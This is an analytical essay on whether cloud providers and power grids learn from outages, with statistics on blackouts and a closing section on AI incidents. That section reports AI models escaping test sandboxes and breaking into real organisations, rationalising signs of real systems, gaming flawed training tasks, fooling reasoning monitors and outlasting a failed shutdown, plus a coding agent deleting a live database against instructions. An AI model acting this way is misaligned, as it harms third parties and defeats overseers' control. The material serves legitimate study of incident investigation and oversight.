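Case studies can make repetition look more common than it is. For a broader view, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) used news reports and public postmortems to examine 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015 in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*. Among outages with an identified cause, software upgrades were the most common at 16%, followed by network failures and bugs at 15% each and configuration at 10%. They found that services with plenty of backup equipment still failed because the recovery steps were themselves flawed, for example when a failure went undetected or a backup did not take over.

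That description would fit most of the outages of 2025 and 2026, which is some evidence that the patterns have lasted a decade. But Gunawi and colleagues could study only failures that companies or journalists had chosen to describe, and many reports gave no cause. Unlike Roggow, who tracked the NTSB's aviation recommendations over time, neither they nor Huang and colleagues tracked promised repairs. Nobody seems to know how often companies complete the repairs they promise in public postmortems.

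More recently, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combined mathematical models, simulations and tests on running systems to predict which settings could leave a service stuck in overload. This approach is promising for fixing a whole class of failures, because engineers can look for the feedback loop that sustains the overload without having to guess what will trigger it.

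Recent outage counts are weaker evidence of whether providers learn from incidents. The monitoring company IncidentHub recorded 4,723 outages at 86 cloud providers in the first half of 2026, and the monthly number rose from January to May. That is about 55 per provider, or two a week, so most must have been minor. A rising count could mean that services are getting worse, that there are more services to fail, or that companies report small problems more openly.

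### Evidence that cloud companies do learn

Growth alone would produce more outages even if each change became safer. One of Cloudflare's systems went through more than 50 releases in a single week of April 2026, or about 2,600 a year at that pace. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, the chance of at least one in a year would be

1 − 0.9999^2600 ≈ 23%.

A company that halves the risk of each release but doubles their number has learned something, although its customers see no improvement.

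Availability figures also look good. A customer who lost Amazon's service for all 15 hours of the October 2025 outage, and at no other time, still had it for 99.8% of the year, which is probably better than many small firms could manage with their own machines. In the Uptime Institute's surveys, the share of data-centre operators reporting an outage in the previous three years fell from 78% in 2020 to 53% in 2024. The survey results mainly reflect power, cooling and equipment at single sites, where the industry has long experience.

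Average availability doesn't measure how many customers lose service at the same time. If a thousand hospitals each lose their computers for 15 hours on different days, patients can go elsewhere. If they all lose them on the same day, the average is the same but the harm is much greater. Moving to the cloud may therefore reduce the total hours lost while making the worst outages more harmful.

Cloudflare also provides the best example of a fix that worked when the same failure happened again. On 2 November 2023 a data centre in Oregon lost power, and parts of the company's control panel and analytics were down for almost two days. Several newer products turned out to depend on that one building. Cloudflare made the repairs its top priority, as it would again in 2025. In March 2024 the data centre lost power again, and the control panel recovered quickly without it. The analytics service,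 where repairs were incomplete, still had trouble.

That evidence is unusually clear because the two events involved the same building and the same stress, less than five months apart. The result also fits the other cases. Companies seem good at preventing an exact repeat of a failure that embarrassed them. They are slower to look for the same weakness in their other products, and slower still to act on another company's postmortem. CrowdStrike's crash showed the danger of sending data files everywhere at once 16 months before Cloudflare's crash did.

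### Rules that require outside review

Outside reviews can reveal facts that a company would be unlikely to volunteer. After the Rogers outage, Canada's telecommunications regulator commissioned a study from the consultancy Xona Partners. Xona found that Rogers had first rated its network upgrade as high-risk, then lowered the rating to low after the early phases went well, so the step that caused the outage received less scrutiny. This is a small example of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. By contrast, CrowdStrike itself chose the two outside firms that it hired to examine its code after its 2024 crash.

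The most substantial new rules come from the European Union, whose Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. Banks and other financial firms must report serious computer failures and their root causes. European supervisors can also designate technology companies as critical to finance, and they named 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can demand documents from these companies, inspect their sites, recommend changes, and fine any that refuse to cooperate with an inquiry.

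The recommendations are not binding. A company has 60 days to either agree to follow a recommendation or explain why it won't, and as a last resort national regulators can tell banks to stop using its service. That threat is hard to carry out against a provider that many banks depend on. The arrangement is closer to the NTSB's than to NERC's, but less public. Neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike was on the first list, and the law protects airlines and hospitals only indirectly, when they use the same services as banks. Britain has had a similar system for finance since January 2025, but it applies only to companies that the Treasury designates.

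Independent inspectors might also have missed the bug in Microsoft's July update, as its own engineers did. Inspectors could more easily have checked whether load tests covered the newest machines, whether servers could restart under a backlog of traffic, and whether Cloudflare's 2019 promise applied to every file that could stop its network.

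## Whether large blackouts have become rarer

NERC has records of large North American blackouts since 1984, while counts of cloud outages go back only a few years. If big failures reliably led to lasting hardening, large blackouts should have become rarer, at least relative to the amount of electricity people use. They had not by 2006. It is much harder to tell what has happened since, because a modest change in the frequency of events that occur about a dozen times a year takes decades to detect.

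### The record from 1984 to 2006

In *Large Blackouts in North America* (2009), Hines, Apt and Talukdar analysed 23 years of reports that utilities submitted to NERC. They merged reports of the same event and excluded voltage reductions and appeals to save power, which don't normally interrupt anyone's supply. They focused on blackouts of at least 300 MW or 50,000 customers, the thresholds for compulsory reporting to the US Department of Energy, because utilities reported smaller ones inconsistently.

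The grid also grew over those years, so 300 MW was a larger share of demand in 1984 than in 2006. Hines and colleagues corrected for this with

adjusted size = reported size × (demand in 2000 / demand in the year of the blackout).

A 300 MW blackout in 1984 therefore counts as 498 MW, and one in 2006 as 279 MW. This lifts more of the older blackouts over the threshold, which should make a decline easier to find. The counts rose anyway:

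| Blackouts counted, after adjusting for growth | Median per year, 1984–1995 | Median per year, 1996–2006 | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50,000 customers | 11 | 23 | 0.3% |
| At least 300 MW | 11 | 17 | 0.3% |
| At least 300 MW, without hurricanes, ice storms, tornadoes and earthquakes | 9 | 13 | 14.7% |
| At least 500 MW | 8 | 12 | 4.7% |

Hines and colleagues rejected the idea that large blackouts were becoming rarer, but did not conclude that they were becoming more common. Much of the recorded increase came after 1998 and involved blackouts affecting fewer than 300,000 customers. Utilities may simply have reported more of these events as federal interest in reliability grew. NERC's data for 1998 are also so incomplete that Hines and colleagues excluded the year from their trend tests, and Hines later noted that that year's great ice storm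 is missing from the paper's list of the largest blackouts.

The data end in 2006, the year before the reliability standards became enforceable, so they can be used to assess only the voluntary system. Even for that system, nobody knows how many blackouts there would have been without the repairs made in those years.

### Why a few blackouts dominate the total

Hines and colleagues also found that the sizes of large blackouts follow a power law, which means that each time size is multiplied by ten, the number of events falls by the same factor. For blackouts above about 1,000 MW, the probability that one exceeds size x is roughly

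P(size > x) = (1,000 / x)^1.2.

A blackout ten times larger is therefore about 16 times rarer. For most familiar quantities, frequency falls far faster with size, as with height, where nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

North America had about 5.3 blackouts a year above 1,000 MW. The formula implies that one as large as the 61,800 MW blackout of 2003 should happen

5.3 × (1,000 / 61,800)^1.2 ≈ 0.038 times a year,

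or about once in 27 years. If sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average, the answer would be about once in a billion years. On this evidence the 2003 blackout was a rare but expected event. The estimate is rough, since the uncertainty in the exponent alone allows anything from 18 to 40 years.

Projections beyond the largest recorded blackout are even weaker. Hines and colleagues calculated that a once-in-a-century blackout would cut off 186,000 MW, about a quarter of US peak demand in 2000. Changing the exponent from 1.2 to 1.15 raises that to 233,000 MW. No North American blackout has come close to either figure.

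A power law also makes averages unstable, because one huge event can outweigh years of ordinary ones. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, measured this for the western grid, which had about five blackouts a year above 100 MW. The average size was around 1,500 MW, with a standard deviation of 4,500 MW. The average for a single year therefore has a standard deviation of

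4,500 / √5 ≈ 2,000 MW,

which is larger than the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Even a ten-year average has only a slightly better than even chance of falling within 500 MW of the true figure. A grid could go through a quiet decade and look much safer without having changed at all.

Carreras and colleagues estimated that western blackouts above 1,000 MW carry about 12 times the total risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW, assuming that larger blackouts also last longer. If cost depends only on the megawatts lost, the ratio falls to less than three, but the large blackouts still carry more total risk. A count of all blackouts above 300 MW consists mainly of the smaller ones, which together do less damage.

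### How long a fair test would take

Suppose a reform cuts the number of large blackouts from 12 a year, roughly the rate Hines and colleagues found, to 9.6, a fall of 20%. If blackouts strike independently, the number of years of data needed both before and after the reform is about

T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²,

where a and b are the yearly rates before and after. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With these rates,

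T = 7.84 × 21.6 / 5.76 ≈ 29 years.

For the standards that took effect in 2007, that means waiting until 2036, and the usable record before 2007 is shorter than 29 years. The largest blackouts are far too few for this kind of test:

| Blackout size | Number per year | Years needed on each side to detect a 20% fall | Years needed to detect a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 MW | 12 | 29 | 4 |
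| At least 1,000 MW | 5.3 | 67 | 9 |
| At least 10,000 MW | 0.33 | More than 1,000 | About 140 |

With 22 usable years of data before the standards and 19 since, a study could probably detect a fall of about a quarter in the frequency of blackouts of at least 300 MW, provided utilities reported them the same way throughout.

NERC's records probably missed some large blackouts before 2007, because reporting was largely voluntary until then. For 2000 to 2006, Hines and colleagues found 148 blackouts of at least 300 MW in federal records, and 19 (13%) were missing from NERC's. Most of the missing ones were storm damage within a single utility's local network. The reform that was supposed to reduce blackouts may also have improved reporting, which would hide some of its effect. If NERC's list included 90% of large blackouts before 2007 and all of them afterwards, a real fall from 12 to 9.6 a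 year would look like a fall from 10.8 to 9.6, which would take about 111 years of data on each side of 2007 to detect.

Europe has had even fewer large blackouts. The International Energy Agency describes the 2025 Iberian blackout as the largest on the continent since Italy's in 2003. Luck could explain the 22-year gap, as it could other long periods without a large blackout.

Carreras and colleagues suggest measuring how far failures spread instead of waiting for blackouts. If each line outage triggers m more on average, the expected total, including the first outage, is 1/(1 − m). Cutting m from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the total from 2 outages to about 1.7. Line outages are common enough for a large utility to estimate m from a single year of records. This would be a much faster way to check whether a reform worked, although it doesn't directly measure how many customers lose power.

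### How growth can use up the repairs

Blackouts might not become rarer even if each one led to a real repair. Carreras, Dobson, Newman and their collaborators developed a computer model, OPA, in which this happens. Demand for electricity grows slowly, overloaded lines fail, and engineers strengthen the lines that failed. While the grid has plenty of spare capacity, few lines fail and engineers make few upgrades, so growing demand uses up the margin. More lines then fail, and the resulting upgrades restore some of the margin. The grid therefore settles near the limit of its capacity, where a small fault can occasionally cause a huge cascade of failures.

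Physicists call this self-organized criticality. Their standard example is a sandpile that grows grain by grain until it is so steep that one more grain can start an avalanche of any size.

Po, Yeung and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality*, built a simpler version of the upgrade model. After each failure, a broken line gets a new capacity of

new capacity = (1 + s) × the current that broke it,

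where s is the safety margin. If s is 10% and the load on the line grows by 2% a year, the margin lasts ln 1.1 / ln 1.02 ≈ 4.8 years. In their simulations, cascade sizes followed the same power law whether the margin was 1% or 320%. That result is less striking than it sounds, because Po and colleagues increased each step in demand along with the margin.

Carreras and colleagues warn that some measures against small blackouts can make large ones more likely, sometimes after a delay. In the model, small failures prompt upgrades. If operators get better at avoiding these failures without adding capacity, demand keeps growing, and more lines are close to their limits when one eventually fails. Other measures reduce blackouts of every size, so the warning is not a reason to tolerate small ones. Po and colleagues propose strengthening lines before they fail, which in their model moves the grid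 away from the critical state.

If the model is right, the overall risk can stay the same even when a fix reaches every line that failed and is still in place decades later. In that case, the fix has not been forgotten, but grid users have offset its benefit by using more power.

### Objections to the upgrade model

In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen used NERC data up to 2002 to challenge the self-organized criticality theory of blackouts. They found that the gaps between blackouts varied more than they thought the theory allowed, and that about 30% of blackouts happened in July and August. Carreras and colleagues replied that the gaps depend on when triggers such as storms arrive, whereas the theory describes how the grid responds to them. A random series of triggers whose rate changes slowly fits the gaps well. This seems a good defence, but it also means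 that the timing of blackouts is not evidence for the theory.

A more direct test is whether past blackouts affect later ones, as they should if each one prompts upgrades. Carreras and colleagues measured this with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a series with no long-term memory and higher if large values tend to follow large values. They found 0.60 to 0.62 for the eastern grid and 0.46 to 0.53 for the western one. These values, based on only 22 years of data, indicate a mild effect in the East and no clear effect in the West.

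*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) offers a simpler explanation for the power law, starting from city sizes, which also follow one. When failing lines split a grid into separate pieces, at least one piece is short of power, and the shortage depends mostly on the largest city involved. On this account, a few blackouts are enormous because a few cities are. The exponents for US cities and US blackouts are similar, which supports this explanation.

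Similar exponents are suggestive, but many unrelated things follow power laws. Nesti and colleagues also simulated failures on a model of the German grid. Even with heavily loaded lines, the network split only once in about 90% of the blackouts, which fits their account better than one in which blackouts grow through a long chain of small steps. However, the model had fewer than 600 nodes, too few to produce a power law.

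Building ahead of demand could make the largest blackouts much rarer if they occur because growth keeps pushing the grid to its limits, but upgrades would help only modestly if city sizes are responsible. Under Nesti and colleagues' formula, reducing the loading of lines from 90% to 80% of their emergency limits would cut the number of very large blackouts by roughly 15%, assuming the grid still broke apart in the same way. They suggest that local generation and storage, which help customers get through a blackout, may be a better use of the money.

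*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reviews these explanations and finds none conclusive. It adds a third, in which engineers concentrate limited resources on the failures they expect, leaving the system exposed to rare ones. Its data on failures of individual components showed mostly random noise, with some signs of self-organized criticality over longer periods. The upgrade model is therefore a reasonable warning about what growth can do to a repaired grid, but not an established explanation of why blackouts have continued.

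### Transmission and generation since 2020

NERC is more optimistic about recent years. In June 2025, NERC (2025) announced that the transmission system was "demonstrably more reliable and resilient", with outages becoming shorter and less severe. The clearest supporting example in its *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) is Hurricane Helene, which caused 431 transmission outages in September 2024, the most from any event since the series began in 2015. NERC reports that crews dealt with 95% of them within 7.6 days, compared with an average of 15 days after earlier Category 4 hurricanes.

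This is good evidence of faster recovery but only partial evidence of hardening, because nearly 50,000 workers from at least 36 states, Washington, D.C., and Canada helped to assess and repair the damage. NERC's average restoration time after hurricanes fell from nine days in 2019–2023 to seven in 2020–2024, but those periods share four years, so the whole drop comes from replacing 2019 with 2024. The average did not change for winter storms and rose slightly for thunderstorms.

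Load shedding ordered by operators also fell, from 70.5 hours in 2021 and 56.5 in 2022 to none in 2023 and less than half an hour in 2024. But all of the 2021 hours came from the February freeze, so two better years are only mildly encouraging.

Generators have been getting less reliable. The American Public Power Association reported that NERC's 2026 report put the forced outage rate of conventional power stations at 9.2% in 2025, compared with a usual 7–8%. The rate measures how often breakdowns make the stations unavailable. Montalbano's *NERC 2026 State of Reliability Bears Warnings for Colorado* reports that the rate for coal plants rose from 11.2% to 14.1% in a year. Utility Dive noted that most large coal units are more than 40 years old, and that neither they nor many gas plants were designed to start and stop as often as they now do.

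Conventional plants performed better than before in the hardest winter week of 2025, which NERC attributes partly to winterization. Owners seem to have fixed the weakness that regulators were checking while ordinary wear increased. One year with more breakdowns does not establish a trend, and reserves usually cover a failed plant. But a grid with more plants out of service has less spare capacity when something else goes wrong.

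### Worse weather or weaker grids

Storms complicate comparisons over time. Hurricanes or winter storms caused ten of the 15 largest blackouts in Hines and colleagues' list, including four caused by hurricanes in 2004 and 2005. Weather contributed to 61 of the 62 largest transmission events between 2020 and 2024, and the other involved contamination by birds.

US customers have also lost more hours of power to major events such as storms. The average customer lost nearly nine hours to these events in 2024, compared with about four hours a year from 2014 to 2023, according to T&D World's *U.S. Power Outages Nearly Double in 2024, Driven by Major Weather Events*. Other outages stayed at about two hours a year. According to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, hurricanes made 2024 the worst year in a decade for hours without power.

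Two recent studies also point to deterioration. ASIS International's *Do You Work in a Power Outage Hot Spot?* reports that researchers examined about 179 million outage records and found that the frequency and duration of US outages each rose by 20% after 2019. One of the researchers, Ali Mostafavi of Texas A&M University, attributed the change to more frequent storms and extreme weather. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The 10 Worst Power Outages in the Central United States Since 2020* reports that all ten of the region's largest outages in the decade it covers came after the start of 2020. If half the decade fell after that date and the outages were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The true probability is higher because bad storm seasons cluster.

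These figures mostly reflect storm damage to local lines, so they are weak evidence about whether cascading failures on the main grid have become more common. They could also rise despite hardening, because more customers can lose power even on a stronger network if storms worsen faster than the network improves.

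## Whether investigations can keep pace with AI components

It takes decades of records to tell whether repairs have made a power grid safer, but an AI model may be in service for only a few months before its maker replaces it. An investigation could therefore finish after the failed component is gone. Few documented failures of operating infrastructure have involved AI, so the best evidence so far comes from AI companies' own test systems.

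### Advice and automatic action

Grid operators mostly use AI to advise people. Forecasting models estimate the next day's demand and the output of wind and solar plants, and a dispatcher decides how to use the estimates. In 2025 PJM announced a project with Google to help its staff process applications to connect power plants, and California's grid operator planned to pilot software that summarises reports of equipment out of service. Staff have at least a chance to catch errors in these tools' output.

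Automatic action is more common in computing. In 2016 Google was using machine learning to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, and staff chose whether to apply them. By 2018 the system was adjusting the cooling itself every few minutes, within limits operators had set. Software work has moved the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs automated reviews of changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets employees use new models with access to the internet and company systems once the models pass a safety review.

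Coding agents, which use an AI model to write and run software with little supervision, have caused some outages. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. In December 2025 Amazon customers in part of China lost access for 13 hours to a tool for tracking their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed a badly configured access role instead, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person.

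Amazon's explanation is right but incomplete. An agent can't delete what it has no permission to delete, but an experienced engineer with the same permission would probably not have deleted a live system, so the agent's judgment was also part of the cause. Both incidents were small compared with a blackout.

### Investigations outlast the models

Anthropic was testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. By September it had deployed two successors, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, or one new version every four months or less. The table compares that pace with the time that passed after some of the main infrastructure failures.

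| Incident | Final report | Binding rule | Full compliance | New model versions before the final report, at one every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | 8 months | 3 years 10 months | No end date, because trees grow back | 2 |
| Chatsworth rail collision, September 2008 | 16 months | 1 month | 12 years 3 months | 4 |
| Texas freeze, February 2021 | 9 months | 8 months (state), 2 years (federal) | Up to 8 years 8 months | 2 |
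| Alaska Airlines door panel, January 2024 | Almost 18 months | 1 day | Before each aircraft flew again, from 3 weeks | 4 |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | 11 months | 6 weeks, for a voltage service already in draft | None, because taking part is voluntary | 2 |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Same day | None | Over 5 months, for the company's own repairs | 0 |

Suppose operators replace model versions at random times, on average every four months, and an investigation takes 11 months, as the Iberian inquiry did. The chance that the version involved is still in service at the end is

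e^(−11/4) ≈ 6%.

An 18-month investigation has about a 1% chance of finishing in time. For an even chance, investigators would need to report within 4 × ln 2 ≈ 2.8 months.

The result depends heavily on how long operators keep a version before replacing it, which can be much longer than the time between releases. Business customers often keep an old version until the supplier withdraws it, and a cautious grid operator might keep one longer than most. If the average is 12 months, the chance that the version is still in use after an 11-month investigation rises to 40%. Companies can also slow their releases. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

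### What survives a new version

An investigation's most useful findings may be about how the model was deployed rather than the model itself. If an agent deleted a database because it had too much access, the remedy is to restrict the access, which also protects against the next version. The same is true of limits on how much an agent can change in an hour, a manual fallback, a complete log of its actions and a staged rollout. Such rules apply to whichever model does the job, much as an airworthiness directive still applies to an aircraft after its owner sells it.

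Other findings go out of date quickly, including how often a particular version misbehaves, which wording of an instruction restrains it, and how reliably a given monitor catches the misbehavior. Someone has to measure these again for each version. An operator that relied on last year's figures would be trusting an untested assumption, as Con Edison did with lightning.

I think some findings lie in between.

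A fault in how a company trains its models can pass from one version to the next. When it does, correcting the fault helps every later version, just as correcting Boeing's factory procedures would protect aircraft it has not yet built.

Even a rule about access can become inadequate, because a barrier that contains one model may not contain a more capable one. The relay setting at Niagara was safe until demand exceeded it. OpenAI had a similar experience in July 2026.

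### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

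OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It began notifying those organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

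Anthropic published its findings nine days after another company's disclosure, which is extremely fast. Cloudflare had still not applied the lesson of CrowdStrike's crash 16 months after it happened. But searching stored records takes much less work than rebuilding a network, so the comparison somewhat favors Anthropic.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and in August Anthropic found a fourth, from January. At least some of the incidents therefore happened well before OpenAI's disclosure. These earlier incidents are evidence that two companies unknowingly shared a weakness, not that one ignored a public warning.

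The same question arises for Meta and Google. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three. Both reports followed OpenAI's disclosure, but the break-ins may have happened earlier, as Anthropic's January incident became public about eight months after it occurred. A test run before 21 July would add to the evidence of a shared weakness, while a later one would suggest that the company had been slow to learn.

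### What Anthropic found and changed

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of the four incidents, though it studied the January one in less depth. All four took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

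It also found faults in the models, which tended to explain away signs that they had reached real systems and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of alignment, meaning how well the models follow human intentions. It now thinks its first account relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Anthropic was right to publish early, since the affected organisations needed to know, but a quick first account of an AI incident may need substantial correction.

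Anthropic then tested newer versions in a simulation based on the incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer versions still had the fault, though to a lesser degree, which weakens the argument that replacing a model makes an investigation obsolete.

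Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it suspects that flawed training tasks contributed. Some tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for getting results, are easier to pass by cheating than by doing the work. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, and misbehaved worse than any production model tested. The experiment is good evidence that bad training tasks can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused these incidents.

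The company had already tried to fix the problem. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. But human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, so flawed tasks stayed in use too long. National Grid's staff had similarly failed to act on the warning from the 2018 oil sample.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its security tests and some training. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape. It also asked outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, state what is out of bounds and watch each run as it happens. Most of these changes should outlast any one model version. How widely they will apply is less certain, because they depend on outside organisations following the practices Anthropic requested.

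### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's response gives a rare chance to see whether a fix worked when a similar problem returned. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it had paused frontier training (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause covered its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and the company was also tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

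On 20 September another research model reached an outside service through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It blocked the gap at two separate layers and decided not to restart the affected run, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

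Detection had improved a great deal between July, when OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim, and September, when its own monitors caught a less serious breach in minutes. Containment had not improved enough to stop a model from escaping again about a month after the company announced tighter controls. The failed shutdown also has precedents, such as the standby generators that did not start at four hospitals in 1965.

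In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further changes, which EconoTimes summarised. The company now trains research models without live internet access, and teams of its own models test the barriers by trying to get out. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Output also stops if that system becomes unavailable, which is probably the most valuable feature because a failed safeguard no longer leaves the model running.

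A rough calculation shows how much the faster halt could matter. In September the model ran for about 165 minutes after the breach. If the monitors again took 15 minutes to raise the alarm, a reviewer received it three minutes later, as in September, and ordered a halt at once, the total would be

15 + 3 + 35/60 ≈ 19 minutes.

Detection takes up most of the remaining time, so the 35-second figure is a poor guide to the total unless the alarm is also quick. The changes rate well on adoption, but the evidence for them comes mainly from OpenAI, and a few weeks is too short a time to judge their endurance or performance.

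### Why AI incidents are hard to investigate

Investigators of the Dali accident reproduced the ship's blackout by disconnecting one wire. AI models, however, usually choose their outputs partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran 43 times with Mythos 5. In nine of those runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

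If the true rate is 9/43, or about 21%, an investigator who repeats the exercise five times has a

(1 − 9/43)⁵ ≈ 31%

chance of never seeing the behaviour. Thirteen repeats would bring the chance below 5%. For behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, it would take about 3,000 repeats, which may be affordable in a simulation but not on a live power grid.

Simulations have their own weakness, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models did better in the British tests. Training may have improved the models, or they may have realised they were being tested. The disagreement matters for hardening because only real improvement would protect anyone outside a test.

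Small changes in a model's input can change what it does. When Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident and reminded the model which systems it was allowed to access, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. An investigator therefore needs a record of everything the model had received, in order.

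Such records may be incomplete or hard to search. Anthropic's first search missed a set of test runs with internet access, so the January incident was not discovered until August. A company that rents a model from a supplier may keep far fewer records than Anthropic does. The Iberian inquiry met a similar obstacle when plant owners had no fault recordings.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can mislead. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing that reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated led them to the same conclusion. Investigators need logs of commands and network traffic that don't depend on the model's explanation.

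Incidents are harder to investigate once the model version involved has been withdrawn, because nobody can replay them on it. Even if the developer still has the old version, it may see little reason to study it. Anthropic gave the January incident less attention partly because it involved an early version of an older model with different training. That was a sensible use of staff, but when models are replaced quickly, such decisions can leave failures only partly explained.

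An AI component's developer controls most of the evidence. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these claims yet. Some technical details might help attackers, which is a reasonable ground for withholding them from the public but a weaker one for withholding them from a state investigator.

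### Duties to report

A legal duty to report incidents would at least ensure that the process of learning from them begins. Since 1 January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

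The definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A model that breaks into a company and copies its data without hurting anyone may fall outside this definition. OpenAI has called for a broader duty. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argued that developers should have to notify an organisation promptly when their models get past its security and gain material access to its systems.

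In the European Union, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. Under a voluntary code of practice, signatories should send a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. With versions lasting four months on average, about 61% would still be in service after 60 days, compared with 6% after an investigation as long as the Iberian one.

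EU lawmakers have postponed the rules most relevant to grid operators from August 2026 to December 2027. Under these rules, the AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in electricity, gas or water supply or in road traffic. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU code, but a developer's report won't necessarily reveal how a power company connected the model to its equipment.

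Voluntary disclosure has filled part of the gap. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, the earliest from the previous October. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to publish ready cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations will take longer, and legal or security concerns can delay any of them. The cases of most interest to outsiders are therefore likely to take the longest to publish.

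### Outside assessors

Outside assessors could check whether a company's account is complete. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, with an option to extend.

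In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements resemble INPO's peer reviews of nuclear plants. An assessor who is already inside can start on the day of an incident, which could save weeks of negotiation over access. But a regulator and an insurer back INPO, while the AI assessors depend largely on contracts with the companies they assess. Their independence will be easier to judge once one of them publishes something a company would rather have kept private.

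Another way to keep pace is to require evidence before anything goes wrong. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation for any frontier reinforcement learning run to continue, with the eventual aim of producing safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. Still, if each version has to be reviewed before release, the reviews cannot fall behind the release schedule.

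### Whether AI can speed up the loop
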